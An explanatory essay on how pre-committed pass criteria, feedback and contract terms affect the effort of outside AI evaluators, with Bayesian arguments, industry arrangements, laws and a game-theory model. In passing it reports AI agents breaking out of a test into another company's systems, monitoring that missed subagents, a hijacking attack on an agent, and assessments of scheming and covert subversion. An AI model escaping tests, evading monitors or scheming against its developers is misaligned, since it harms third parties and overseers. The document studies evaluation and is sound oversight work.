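# Pass criteria fixed in advance and the effort of third-party AI evaluators

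## Why does it matter how hard an outside AI evaluator looks?

A third-party AI evaluation is an examination of an AI system by a person or organization outside the company that developed it. Some evaluators test the system by attacking it or setting it dangerous tasks, and record where it fails. Others review the developer's evidence and judge whether it supports the developer's claims. The commissioning party orders the evaluation and sets its terms. It can be the developer, a regulator, an insurer or a fund that several companies pay into, but at present it is mostly the developer. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes outside evaluations of the most advanced systems as arrangements that developers either opt into or pay for, and in both cases the developer controls the terms.

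The usual argument for outside evaluation is that companies have a conflict of interest when they test their own systems. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) quotes Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, complaining that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". At the same workshop, Lama Ahmad of OpenAI listed the outside work her company drew on, including a network of red teamers (people who deliberately try to make a system misbehave), specialist assessments by bodies such as government AI safety institutes, and independent research. Outside evaluation has since spread, and rule-makers in the EU and Illinois now provide for it, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes.

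What counts as a failure depends on the harm that people fear. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, describe how evaluators usually test for dangerous capabilities. They list the ways a system could do harm, design stand-in tasks for them, and try to get the model to perform those tasks. If it can, there is a consequence, such as a delayed release. A failure can also be a safeguard that an attacker gets round, or a tendency to deceive users. Even counting failures requires a rule for what to count. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the example of Claude 2, an early model. Anthropic reported in its documentation that four of 328 test prompts drew a reply more harmful than a standard refusal. But the testers had sampled five replies to each prompt, and the published figures don't show how many of the 1,640 replies were harmful.

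A pass criterion is the rule that determines which results are acceptable. A qualifying failure is a confirmed failure severe enough to count under that rule, and a clean result is a report that the evaluator found no qualifying failures.

Buck, who writes about AI risk on the forum LessWrong, calls running tests "fact generation" and reviewing a developer's material "evidence analysis". The non-profit METR has done both. It tests models for dangerous capabilities, and it reviewed a report by Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models. Buck thinks the skills differ so much that one organisation need not do both jobs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits that combine the two, and ranks those audits by how much the auditor checks directly and how much it takes on trust. Effort is difficult to see in either job. A tester may try three versions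 of an attack or thirty, and a reviewer may recompute the developer's figures or simply copy them.

### The terms, in a house survey

A couple about to buy an old house hire a surveyor to look for faults. The surveyor's effort is how hard he looks in any given hour, such as whether he lifts the carpets, crawls under the floor and holds a damp meter to every wall. Duration is how many hours he works. The couple's pass criterion might be that only faults costing more than £5,000 to repair count. If they bind themselves before he arrives to that figure, and to what they will do if he finds such a fault, they have made a pre-commitment. Halfway through, he rings them about a cracked lintel. They can tell him whether it is serious enough, or they can thank him and say nothing more. Feedback is anything they tell him about the validity, severity or sufficiency of his findings.

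The surveyor has to do the cold, dirty crawl under the floor, but the couple are left with any rot he misses, and they cannot tell from his report whether he went down there. Economists call it moral hazard when the party paying for a costly action cannot see whether the other party took it. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) states the condition for this problem in a form that goes back to the economist Bengt Holmström. Let G be the total gain from some extra effort, c its cost to the person who makes it, and s that person's share of the gain. The effort is worth making when G is larger than c, but the person has no selfish reason to make it when s × G is smaller than c. Suppose an hour under the floor costs the surveyor £100 and saves £1,000 on average. The hour is well worth spending, but if his share of the saving is 5%, or £50, he does better to stay upstairs.

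Moral hazard may tempt surveyors to search less carefully, but not all of them will give in, because professional pride and fear for their reputation encourage diligence. The temptation may remain when software does the searching. Malenfant built a text game in which a language-model agent could either keep a small reward or pay to uncover a hazard that threatened its partner. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never paid when its own return was just below the cost, and always paid when the return was just above it. Anthropic's Fable 5 paid in 97.9% of the decisions where paying left it worse off. A game differs considerably from a safety evaluation, but the difference between the two models is a reason not to assume that all automated testers will search equally diligently.

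### What a clean result is worth

When the surveyor finds dry rot, the couple can go and look at it, so it hardly matters how hard he searched. When he finds nothing, the value of his report depends mostly on his effort. An AI evaluation has the same asymmetry, and Bayes' rule shows how large it is.

Suppose the commissioning party believes, before any testing, that a system has a qualifying failure with probability 0.3. Call d the detection probability: the chance that the evaluator's search finds the failure if it is there. Suppose also that the evaluator confirms every finding, so that a sound system always gets a clean result. Then there are two routes to a clean result. Either the failure is present and the evaluator missed it, which has probability 0.3 × (1 − d), or there was no failure, which has probability 0.7. The chance that a failure is present after a clean result is the first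 of these as a share of both:

P(failure | clean) = 0.3 × (1 − d) / [0.3 × (1 − d) + 0.7]

A careful search with d = 0.8 gives 0.06 / 0.76, or about 0.08, while a careless search with d = 0.25 gives 0.225 / 0.925, or about 0.24.

| Detection probability of the search | Chance of a failure after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 0 (nobody looked) | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 |
| 0.8 | 0.08 |
| 0.95 | 0.02 |

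The two reports can be identical word for word. A reader who wrongly assumes the evaluator was careful will put the risk at 0.08 when it is 0.24. A reader who thinks the evaluator was equally likely to be careful or careless should put it at about 0.17. That reader should also raise the probability of carelessness from 0.50 to about 0.55, because careless searches come back clean more often than careful ones (92.5% of the time against 76%).

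Kaur derives a more general version that also covers procedures that sometimes produce harmful output from an acceptable system. The weight of a clean result then depends on how much more often the procedure succeeds against bad systems than against acceptable ones. To learn the success rate against bad systems, d, an evaluator has to run the procedure on a model known to have the capability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such reference models and that "almost none report the resulting rate". A reader of a clean result therefore usually has to guess at d.

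In practice, people tend to guess generously. Barnett and Thiergart point out that evaluation-based safety plans assume a model probably lacks a dangerous capability if evaluators could not make it do well on the test tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) rejects that inference because red teams often miss bugs, particularly when they have limited access or resources.

Overestimating a search's chance of finding something can mislead people who rely on its result. After Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, two ships listened for the acoustic beacons on its flight recorders for 31 days and heard nothing. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) describes how analysts later used Bayes' rule to account for that result. They assumed that the ships had a 0.77 chance of hearing a beacon within 1,730 metres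 of their path, so they lowered the probability that the wreck was in the waters the ships had covered. But the wreck was in those waters, and the true detection probability was probably close to zero, because a beacon that investigators recovered gave no signal even on a fully charged battery. The analysts had also drawn a second map on the assumption that the beacons had failed, and the wreck lay in one of its high-probability areas.

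Medicine has larger numbers, though they are harder to interpret. *Interval Colorectal Cancers in a Fecal Immunochemical Test–Based Screening Program* compares hospitals by how often their colonoscopies found adenomas, the growths from which bowel cancer can develop. It counts 557 later cancers among 38,784 people examined where detection was low, and 146 among 50,010 examined where it was high. Detection improved a good deal over the years of the programme, so the low-detection patients may have had more time to develop cancer. That probably explains some of the gap, but a fivefold difference in raw rates seems too large for it to explain entirely.

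### Why hours, test counts and page counts mislead

A commissioning party that cannot see an evaluator's effort will look for something it can count, such as hours. Research on colonoscopy has tested whether requiring more time improves results. Doctors inspect the bowel wall while withdrawing the instrument, so withdrawal time is a reasonable measure of how long they looked. *Effect of institution-wide policy of colonoscopy withdrawal time* (2008) describes an institution that asked all 42 of its endoscopists to take at least seven minutes. Over 23,910 procedures, compliance rose from 65% to almost 100%. The high initial compliance left limited room for improvement, but the number of polyps found per examination, 0.48 at the start, did not rise overall or for polyps of any size.

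Time spent looking has some value as a signal. *Association Between Colonoscopy Withdrawal Time and Adenoma Detection* finds that detection rises steadily with withdrawal time. The relation is only moderate, with a score of 0.701 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction. This means that if one examination found an adenoma and another did not, the one that found it was longer about 70% of the time. The medical digest NEJM Clinician asked whether long examinations find more or are a marker of thorough doctors. If they are a marker, a seven-minute minimum will weaken it, because less thorough doctors will also take seven minutes.

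Test counts have a similar weakness. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Kaur calculates that a model which gives a harmful reply once in a thousand prompts would have a 59.4% chance of passing all 520. That figure assumes the prompts are independent, but test writers commonly produce them in families from a few templates. With 25 prompts to a family and a correlation of 0.1 within each, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 150 independent ones. Kaur would count a hundred attempts as a single trial if an expert adapted each attack to the last reply. An evaluator can therefore multiply the test count easily by rewording old prompts, while the work that raises d, such as thinking up a new kind of attack, may add only one test to the total.

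The share of attacks that succeed is also a poor measure unless the conditions match. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when such success rates can measure a system's safety, and warns against comparing raw figures. The length of the report is a poor measure too, because pages are easy to write and even a long account of what the evaluator tried leaves out what it did not think of trying. Brundage and colleagues found that public descriptions of outside testing often lack even basic details of method.

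### Effort, access and skill

An evaluator can miss a failure even when it works hard. The crews who listened for the Air France beacons worked for a month, and more diligence would not have helped. In AI evaluation, the most common reason for such a miss is lack of access. Most outside evaluators of advanced systems can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* observes that they have typically tested a saved version of the model this way, without seeing the developer's live internal systems. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites studies in which such output-only testing under-detects risks. Developers have also reportedly imposed very short deadlines, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. Whoever sets such a deadline knows that it shortens the evaluation.

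Examiners can also miss things because they lack skill. *The impact of endoscopist performance and patient factors on distal adenoma detection* finds that doctors were more likely to detect adenomas after their first 500 examinations, which suggests that they learn to see what they once overlooked. The same study finds an almost fivefold higher incidence of cancer in the lower bowel among people whose examiners had low detection rates. Those rates reflect both skill and effort, and a patient can't tell the two apart. Brundage and colleagues report that AI testing also depended on both as of December 2025: effort varied substantially between assessments, red teaming depended on the skill of the red teamer, and most evaluators had only black-box access, meaning access to inputs and outputs.

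Shortages of access, skill and effort all lower the detection probability and end in the same clean report, but they need different remedies. A commissioning party can grant access or bargain for it, and both sides will know whether the evaluator got it. It can judge skill from the evaluator's record and training. But the evaluator chooses how much effort to make each day, after signing the contract and out of the commissioning party's sight. As a rough test, the shortage was one of effort if the same people, with the same access, would have found the failure had they had more reason to look. The terms of the contract can help reduce a shortage of effort.

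Almost any commissioning party can set two of those terms, since neither requires it to watch the evaluator at work. It can fix the pass criterion before testing starts and bind itself to it, or keep the right to decide later what is good enough. During testing, it can tell the evaluator how it has judged the findings so far, or keep quiet. How does a fixed criterion change how hard and how long an evaluator searches, given that every fruitless week makes it less likely that there is anything left to find? And does feedback make the evaluator search harder, or does it mainly show the evaluator when it can ease off?

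## What do current evaluation arrangements fix in advance?

As of late 2026, contracts for outside AI evaluation usually settle what the evaluator may look at, how long the work lasts and who may edit the report. The published terms seldom state which findings would make a system unacceptable. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a detailed proposal for better contracts, recommends that developer and evaluator agree on access, security, independence and legal protection before work begins, but it does not include a pass criterion. It calls the choice of criteria for escalating a finding an important question and leaves it open.

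### Evaluators inside the company

The biggest recent change is in evaluators' access. An embedded evaluator works in the developer's offices, uses its internal systems, speaks to its staff and reads its documents. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, committed his company to hosting such evaluators, with desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of its own risk-assessment teams. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, then promised outside evaluators "employee-like access".

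Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting company Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will red-team models, test their safeguards and assess their alignment, meaning how far they act as their developers intend. Anthropic has since admitted six METR researchers. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report, describes their access as roughly comparable to that of Anthropic's risk teams. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues.

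OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, each with a narrower task. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the AI commentator thezvi, reproduces much of the announcement. Apollo Research will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

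Critics quickly pointed out that this fell far short of what an employee can see. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale complains that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but OpenAI conceded in a footnote that METR's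 assessment would be less expansive than the one METR had proposed.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which came out before OpenAI's agreements, asks for much more. It proposes that evaluators stay continuously, with the same access as senior staff who do similar work, and that the developer give a reason whenever it refuses a request. At a minimum, evaluators would examine how the developer monitors and restricts its own AI agents and whether its models are aligned. Detailed public reports would follow at least every quarter.

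### Who pays

Anthropic pays Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic justifies paying by the urgency of the work and wants pooled or government money to replace its own in the long term. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. The deal is not exclusive, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, so Accenture can evaluate other developers and Anthropic can bring in other evaluators.

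The two companies do other business together. In December, Anthropic (2025) announced that they were forming a joint business group and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude, Anthropic's model. This is in tension with a public letter that more than 100 AI researchers signed on the day of the evaluation deal. The letter says that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers of the most advanced AI, and should accept no payment that depends on what they find. Read literally, the payment condition would rule out a bonus for finding a failure as well as one for finding none.

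METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and Anthropic was discussing an arrangement in which METR would use its own funds. Critics, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Governments fund the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which test OpenAI's models under voluntary agreements. So OpenAI doesn't pay these institutes, but it can decline to renew their access.

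### Three different thresholds

People use "threshold" for three different things that a developer can fix in advance. The first is a capability level that triggers safeguards, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. The second is a standard that the safeguards must meet, such as filters blocking 99% of requests for such help. The third is the pass criterion for a single engagement with an outside evaluator. For example, a developer might hire a team for three weeks and promise to delay the release if the team finds a way past the filters that works on most requests. A developer can publish one of these thresholds and leave the other two vague.

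Capability levels are the most public of the three. Google DeepMind's published Frontier Safety Framework defines Critical Capability Levels for misuse, AI research and misalignment, and sets an alert threshold below each one. If a model does not reach the alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that models it develops before the next regular round of tests will not reach the critical level, so one test result can cover several models.

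Standards for what counts as safe enough are often less clear. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, claiming that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports that the document did not define "severe harm". The outside reviewers had to define it themselves, as a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. DeepMind had listed objections to its own argument, but it did not quantify the remaining risk or explain why that risk was acceptable.

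The reviewers also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide whether to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro or had written it as exploratory research. They were unsure, too, whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They judged the document by the standards appropriate to a deployment decision, and found that DeepMind's tests only weakly supported the claim that the model lacked the relevant abilities in actual use. If DeepMind meant the document as research, that verdict is harsh. The reviewers attributed the gaps to the state of the field and praised DeepMind for publishing the case at all. But no criterion had been fixed in advance, so they had to choose one after DeepMind had finished its argument.

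Public pass marks are rarest for single engagements. The closest example is OpenAI's agreement with Apollo, which names four claims for Apollo to assess: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests and red teaming do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. OpenAI published these claims before the work started, and they look strict, since one confirmed attempt at subversion would refute the claim about internal use. But somebody still has to judge what counts as subversion and how demanding a test must be to count as "strong", and the claims include no figure for either. They also don't commit OpenAI to act if one turns out to be false.

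Other arrangements leave the criterion to the evaluator. METR will set its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI has selected, and will revise its searches as it goes. According to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before control their own methods, evaluation criteria and conclusions. This protects the evaluator's independence, but the developer has promised nothing about which results it will accept. Even if the evaluator fixes its own criterion before it starts, it can't bind the developer to act on it.

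### How long evaluators get

The engagements for which the public record gives a length differ enormously.

| Engagement | People | Time |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, monitoring of AI agents (March 2026) | 1 | 3 weeks |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, Hugging Face incident (July–August 2026) | 3 | 6 days on site |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, monitoring of AI agents (July–August 2026) | 2 | 3 weeks |
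| Review of DeepMind's safety case (published April 2026) | 6 | About one day a week each for 3 months |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI (announced November 2026) | 6 | 4 months |
| Transluce at OpenAI (announced November 2026) | Not stated | 6 weeks, then about 8 weeks in early 2027 |

Apollo will put in about 24 person-months if all six of its people work full time, while METR's first stay at Anthropic took less than one person-month. These figures measure the time spent, but not how hard the evaluators look.

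The investigation of the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into another company's systems, shows how a short stay can limit a search. OpenAI and the investigators had planned two days on site. OpenAI later agreed to two more visits so that the investigators could clear up questions and address weaknesses in earlier drafts of their report. Even with six days, they had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The investigators also could not query the model involved, so more days alone would not have solved every problem.

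Evaluators can record an exploitable flaw as harmless if they stop work a little too early. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI found two security holes in ChatGPT Agent and at first thought them useless to attackers because of the system's other protections. The team then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the resulting attack worked about half the time.

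*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* compares three ways to set the length of an assessment. A fixed period makes costs predictable, but a hard deadline may discourage evaluators from following up something unexpected. With a flexible period, the work continues until it meets completion criteria that both sides set beforehand, such as finishing a list of tests or answering each question to an agreed level of confidence, perhaps with a maximum length. A continuous presence has no end date. The paper favors a continuous presence because developers' systems change quickly, with flexible periods as a stopgap.

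A completion criterion defines when an evaluator has done enough work. Unlike a pass criterion, it does not define which findings matter. An evaluator could complete every test and still not know whether a weakness it found would delay a release. According to the paper, disputes are likely even over completion, since the developer and evaluator may disagree about whether the evidence is sufficient.

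### What evaluators hear during the work

Government testers seem to have had fairly regular feedback. UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, with access to versions that had some protections removed. TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI* summarises OpenAI's account, in which the two sides met weekly and talked between meetings. The institute's testing led to more than a dozen vulnerability reports, and OpenAI responded with changes ranging from policy enforcement to retraining. OpenAI took no more than one business day to fix the two security holes that CAISI had found.

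Evaluators get some feedback when a developer fixes a problem they found. During its first stay at Anthropic, METR discovered that the company's monitoring missed "subagents", helper programs that an AI agent starts to do part of its task. Anthropic fixed the bug in less than 24 hours. METR could reasonably conclude from this that the finding was valid and that Anthropic thought it serious. But an evaluator can't learn from a quick fix whether the developer has now seen enough evidence, or whether three more bugs of the same kind would change any decision.

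The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case worked with very little feedback. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end. In between, the reviewers had to produce for themselves much of what they thought the safety case should have contained, including an analysis of how the model could cause harm. Barrett and colleagues write that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early, on grounds they had already found, and asked for the missing material before spending more time on it. The limited contact therefore prolonged their work, though some of that work had value. They thought reviewers should do some analysis on their own before hearing the developer's view, to avoid being biased by it.

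Apollo's agreement provides for more formal feedback. Apollo can publish something it learns from an employee only if it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. An attestation confirms that a finding is correct, and when OpenAI declines to give one, Apollo can say so publicly. But the rule is meant to control publication and doesn't oblige OpenAI to tell Apollo how serious it considers a finding. The other exchanges described here seem to have come from good working relationships. None of the accounts mentions a contractual duty for the developer to tell evaluators during the work how it has judged their findings.

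### Who decides what follows

In early October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were still negotiating over who would control the evaluators' reports. Both companies were seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October, according to people familiar with the talks cited by The Indian Express. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It did reserve the right to approve reports by firms new to the work.

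The system Anthropic then set up has three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. METR is so far the only evaluator in the top tier. Anthropic has given up its right to block METR's reports and can ask for removals only in narrow categories, such as customer data or details of a model's architecture. METR can tell the public what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified.

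OpenAI's terms vary by assessor. It can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Terms were stricter in the summer, when METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring of its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received all 61 pages of their findings while the public got a broad summary, and that the evaluators could not reveal where OpenAI had made redactions. Evaluators have one less reason to look for problems if their best findings may never be published.

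Publishing a finding doesn't settle what the developer does about it. METR's report on its first stay at Anthropic describes no formal process for handling a refusal by Anthropic to fix a weakness. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes making a senior employee accountable for the response, with serious or unresolved concerns going to the board and, later on, to a government body. Someone with authority would then read the findings, but the developer would still decide how to respond only after they are in. Transluce's second assessment, which OpenAI plans for early 2027, is meant to include information on how test results inform decisions to release a model, so Transluce will presumably do its first six weeks of work without that information.

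Developers also keep some discretion over whether outside evaluation happens. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's safety policies provide for external evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI's "when available and feasible". The companies can rewrite these policies themselves. They now also face some political pressure to accept outside evaluation. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI linking its November agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary accord in which AI companies agreed to independent assessment of their safety controls.

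### What the law requires

In the EU, the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. An appendix to its safety chapter requires companies that sign the Code to ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". This requirement fixes who does the testing. A qualified and independent evaluator is probably more likely to be careful, but neither quality obliges it to keep trying after 29 attacks have failed.

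California passed SB 813 in September 2026. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* explains that the law lets organizations earn a state designation as independent verifiers by demonstrating expertise, independence and documented methods. Organizations must have the designation by 2028, but no developer has to hire one. A companion bill, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. The state can use documented methods to weed out an evaluator that plans to do too little, but they are less help against one that writes a thorough plan and then carries it out half-heartedly. Registration identifies the auditor but doesn't by itself set a level of effort.

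Illinois goes further. From 2028, SB 315 requires large developers of the most advanced AI to hire a third party for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the relevant section of the law, including its duty to publish a framework describing how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. The audit therefore has a criterion fixed in advance, which most voluntary arrangements lack. But since the developer writes the framework, it probably has considerable influence over what the auditor looks for. The annual requirement also doesn't specify how thorough the audit must be. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill in the US Congress, would increase the frequency to every six months.

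Under a Connecticut pilot programme that became law in May 2026, the state sets the risk standards for AI systems, rather than the developer or the evaluator. It can choose up to five verification organizations to assess systems against those standards.

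## Does a promise to stop at the first acceptable result bring more effort?

*Dynamics of Delegated Search* (Rahmani and Ramachandran, 2016) describes, with names disguised, an Indian insurance company that hired an advertising agency to make a television commercial and had about ten weeks to find one. The insurer would accept a commercial only if tests showed that at least 60% of viewers remembered the brand. The agency's first attempts fell short, so it put more creative talent on the job, and its next commercial passed. The insurer had kept the right to ask for more even after receiving an acceptable commercial. If it had promised to take the first one that passed, it would have lost the chance of a better one, but the agency might have put its best people on the job sooner.

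Rahmani and Ramachandran (2021), in *Delegating Innovation Projects with Deadline*, answer that question with a game-theoretic model. They compare two contracts between a client and an outside provider. Under committed stopping, the first acceptable solution ends the project and the provider gets its money. Under open-ended stopping, which they call flexible, the client may ask for another solution after an acceptable one. (Their 2016 draft has a third arrangement, silent open-ended stopping, in which the client also doesn't tell the provider how it judged earlier solutions.)

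Under both contracts, the provider knows in advance what counts as acceptable. The model therefore isolates the second part of a pre-commitment, the promise about what happens once a result meets the criterion, and doesn't compare a clear criterion with a vague one.

Both kinds of contract exist. When Xerox hired a small company called Jetfax to design fax hardware, it committed to the first design that passed its acceptance tests, and the schedule allowed three rounds. PayPal's contract with Workstage for a new office let PayPal request more designs even if it already had feasible ones. Rahmani and Ramachandran think their model explains why some clients give up the right to continue. A simpler explanation for some of these contracts is that a fax unit that passes every test may be nearly as useful to Xerox as a better one, whereas an office can always be improved.

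### The model

The client needs a solution by a deadline, which leaves time for a fixed number of rounds. In each round, the provider decides how hard to work and delivers one solution. The client can't see the provider's effort and can learn how good the solution is only by paying for an evaluation, such as a focus group or a crash test.

A solution's quality is the money the client would make by using it, and depends on effort and luck. A solution is acceptable only if its quality is above zero. Earlier solutions stay available, so the client can always use the best one so far. When the project ends, the client pays the provider a fixed sum if there is at least one acceptable solution, however good it is, and nothing otherwise.

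Let q be the chance that a round produces an acceptable solution. Hard work raises q. The chance that a round's solution has a quality above x is then

P(quality > x) = q × e^(−x/k)

where k is the average quality of an acceptable solution. Rahmani and Ramachandran treat k as the provider's capability. No solution is so good that a better one is impossible, but the better the first solution is, the less likely the second is to beat it.

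This two-round example takes its probabilities and costs from one of the article's figures. Hard work succeeds with probability 0.8 and costs the provider 2, low effort succeeds with probability 0.25 and costs 0.4, and each evaluation costs the client 0.5. The example also assumes a capability of k = 10 and a payment of 5, with sums of money in thousands of dollars. The results below are calculated from these numbers to illustrate the model, and the article does not report them.

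### Why keeping the option open looks better

A client with open-ended stopping can do everything a committed client can, including stop at the first acceptable solution. It can also reject a mediocre solution, at least for now, and risk only the cost of one more evaluation. Rahmani and Ramachandran prove that open-ended stopping is always at least as good for the client if the provider behaves the same way under both contracts (their Lemma 2).

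If the provider in the example worked hard in every round regardless of the contract, the client would expect to earn about 7.01 with open-ended stopping and 4.20 with committed stopping. If the provider always put in low effort, the client would expect 1.51 with open-ended stopping and 1.31 with committed stopping.

Open-ended stopping is also at least as good when there is no deadline (Lemma 1). The provider can then keep trying until something works, so it chooses the effort level with the lower average cost per success. That cost is 2 / 0.8 = 2.5 for hard work and 0.4 / 0.25 = 1.6 for low effort. The provider therefore makes a low effort in every round under either contract, and the client gains nothing by promising to stop at the first acceptable result. The proof assumes that hard work costs at least as much per success as low effort, which seems reasonable if a provider does the easiest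 useful work first.

But most projects have deadlines, and most providers can change how hard they work. When both are true, the argument for open-ended stopping does not always hold, and the client can do better by committing itself (Proposition 1).

### Why providers put off hard work

In the last round, hard work costs the provider 1.6 more than low effort and raises its chance of success by 0.55, so it is worthwhile if success brings in more than 1.6 / 0.55, or about 2.91. If nothing acceptable has turned up yet, success brings in the full payment of 5. The provider therefore works hard, and its expected profit from the round is 0.8 × 5 − 2 = 2.

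Now go back to the first round. Under committed stopping, the provider chooses its effort to maximize

−c + q × p + (1 − q) × U

where c is the cost of the effort, p is the payment and U is what the provider expects to earn from the next round if this one fails. Since U is 2, failure in the first round is not a disaster. Success brings in 5 but gives up a second chance worth 2, so it is worth only 3. This is why providers postpone effort: the same success is worth 5 in the last round and 3 in the first. Nobody in the model is lazy or bad at planning. A provider with a second chance simply has less reason to spend money on the first one.

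In the example, 3 is still slightly more than 2.91, so the provider works hard from the start under committed stopping. Open-ended stopping makes early success a little less attractive, because the client may respond to an acceptable solution by asking for another. Suppose the first solution has quality x. The provider is already sure of its payment, since the client can fall back on that solution, so it makes only a low effort in the second round. That effort improves on the first solution by 0.25 × 10 × e^(−x/10) on average. The client asks for another solution if this exceeds the evaluation cost of 0.5, which happens when x is below about 16.1. Rahmani and Ramachandran prove that there is always a single cut-off of this kind, and that it is higher when the provider is more capable or evaluation costs less (Proposition 2).

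Only 20% of acceptable solutions are good enough to reach 16.1. The provider therefore has an 80% chance of having to do another round, at a cost of 0.4, after it has already produced something acceptable. In general, if s is the chance that the client stops at an acceptable solution and L is the cost of low effort, the provider now maximizes

−c + q × [p − (1 − s) × L] + (1 − q) × U

The new term is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. Success in the first round is now worth 5 − 2 − 0.32 = 2.68, which is less than 2.91, so the provider chooses low effort.

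The client can overcome this reluctance with a higher payment. The provider works hard in the first round if the payment is above about 4.55 under committed stopping, or above about 6.15 under open-ended stopping. An expected nuisance of only 0.32 raises the necessary payment by 1.6 because a higher payment also makes the second chance more valuable. Each extra dollar of payment adds 80 cents to the value of the second chance, so it adds just 20 cents to the value of early success.

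Proposition 3 generalizes this result. The payment needed for hard work in the first round is never higher under committed stopping than under open-ended stopping. The gap grows or stays the same as the provider becomes more capable or evaluation becomes cheaper. Below a certain payment, 2.91 in the example, the provider never works hard under either contract.

### What the promise gains and costs the client

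With a payment of 5, the two contracts lead to quite different projects.

| | Committed stopping | Open-ended stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Effort in the first round | High | Low |
| Chance of an acceptable solution in the first round | 80% | 25% |
| Chance of an acceptable solution by the deadline | 96% | 85% |
| Expected number of rounds | 1.20 | 1.95 |
| Provider's expected spending on effort | 2.40 | 1.98 |
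| Provider's expected profit | 2.40 | 2.27 |
| Client's expected profit | 4.20 | 3.58 |

Open-ended stopping makes the search longer but less intense. The project almost always goes to a second round, yet the provider puts less total effort into it. A client that judged diligence by the project's length would wrongly conclude that the provider works harder under open-ended stopping.

The client gains about 0.62 by committing to stop at the first acceptable result. If the provider made a low effort in the first round under both contracts, the client would lose 0.20 by giving up the right to continue. But the promise also leads the provider to work hard in the first round, which adds about 0.82. The provider is better off too, so neither side would object to the promise at this payment.

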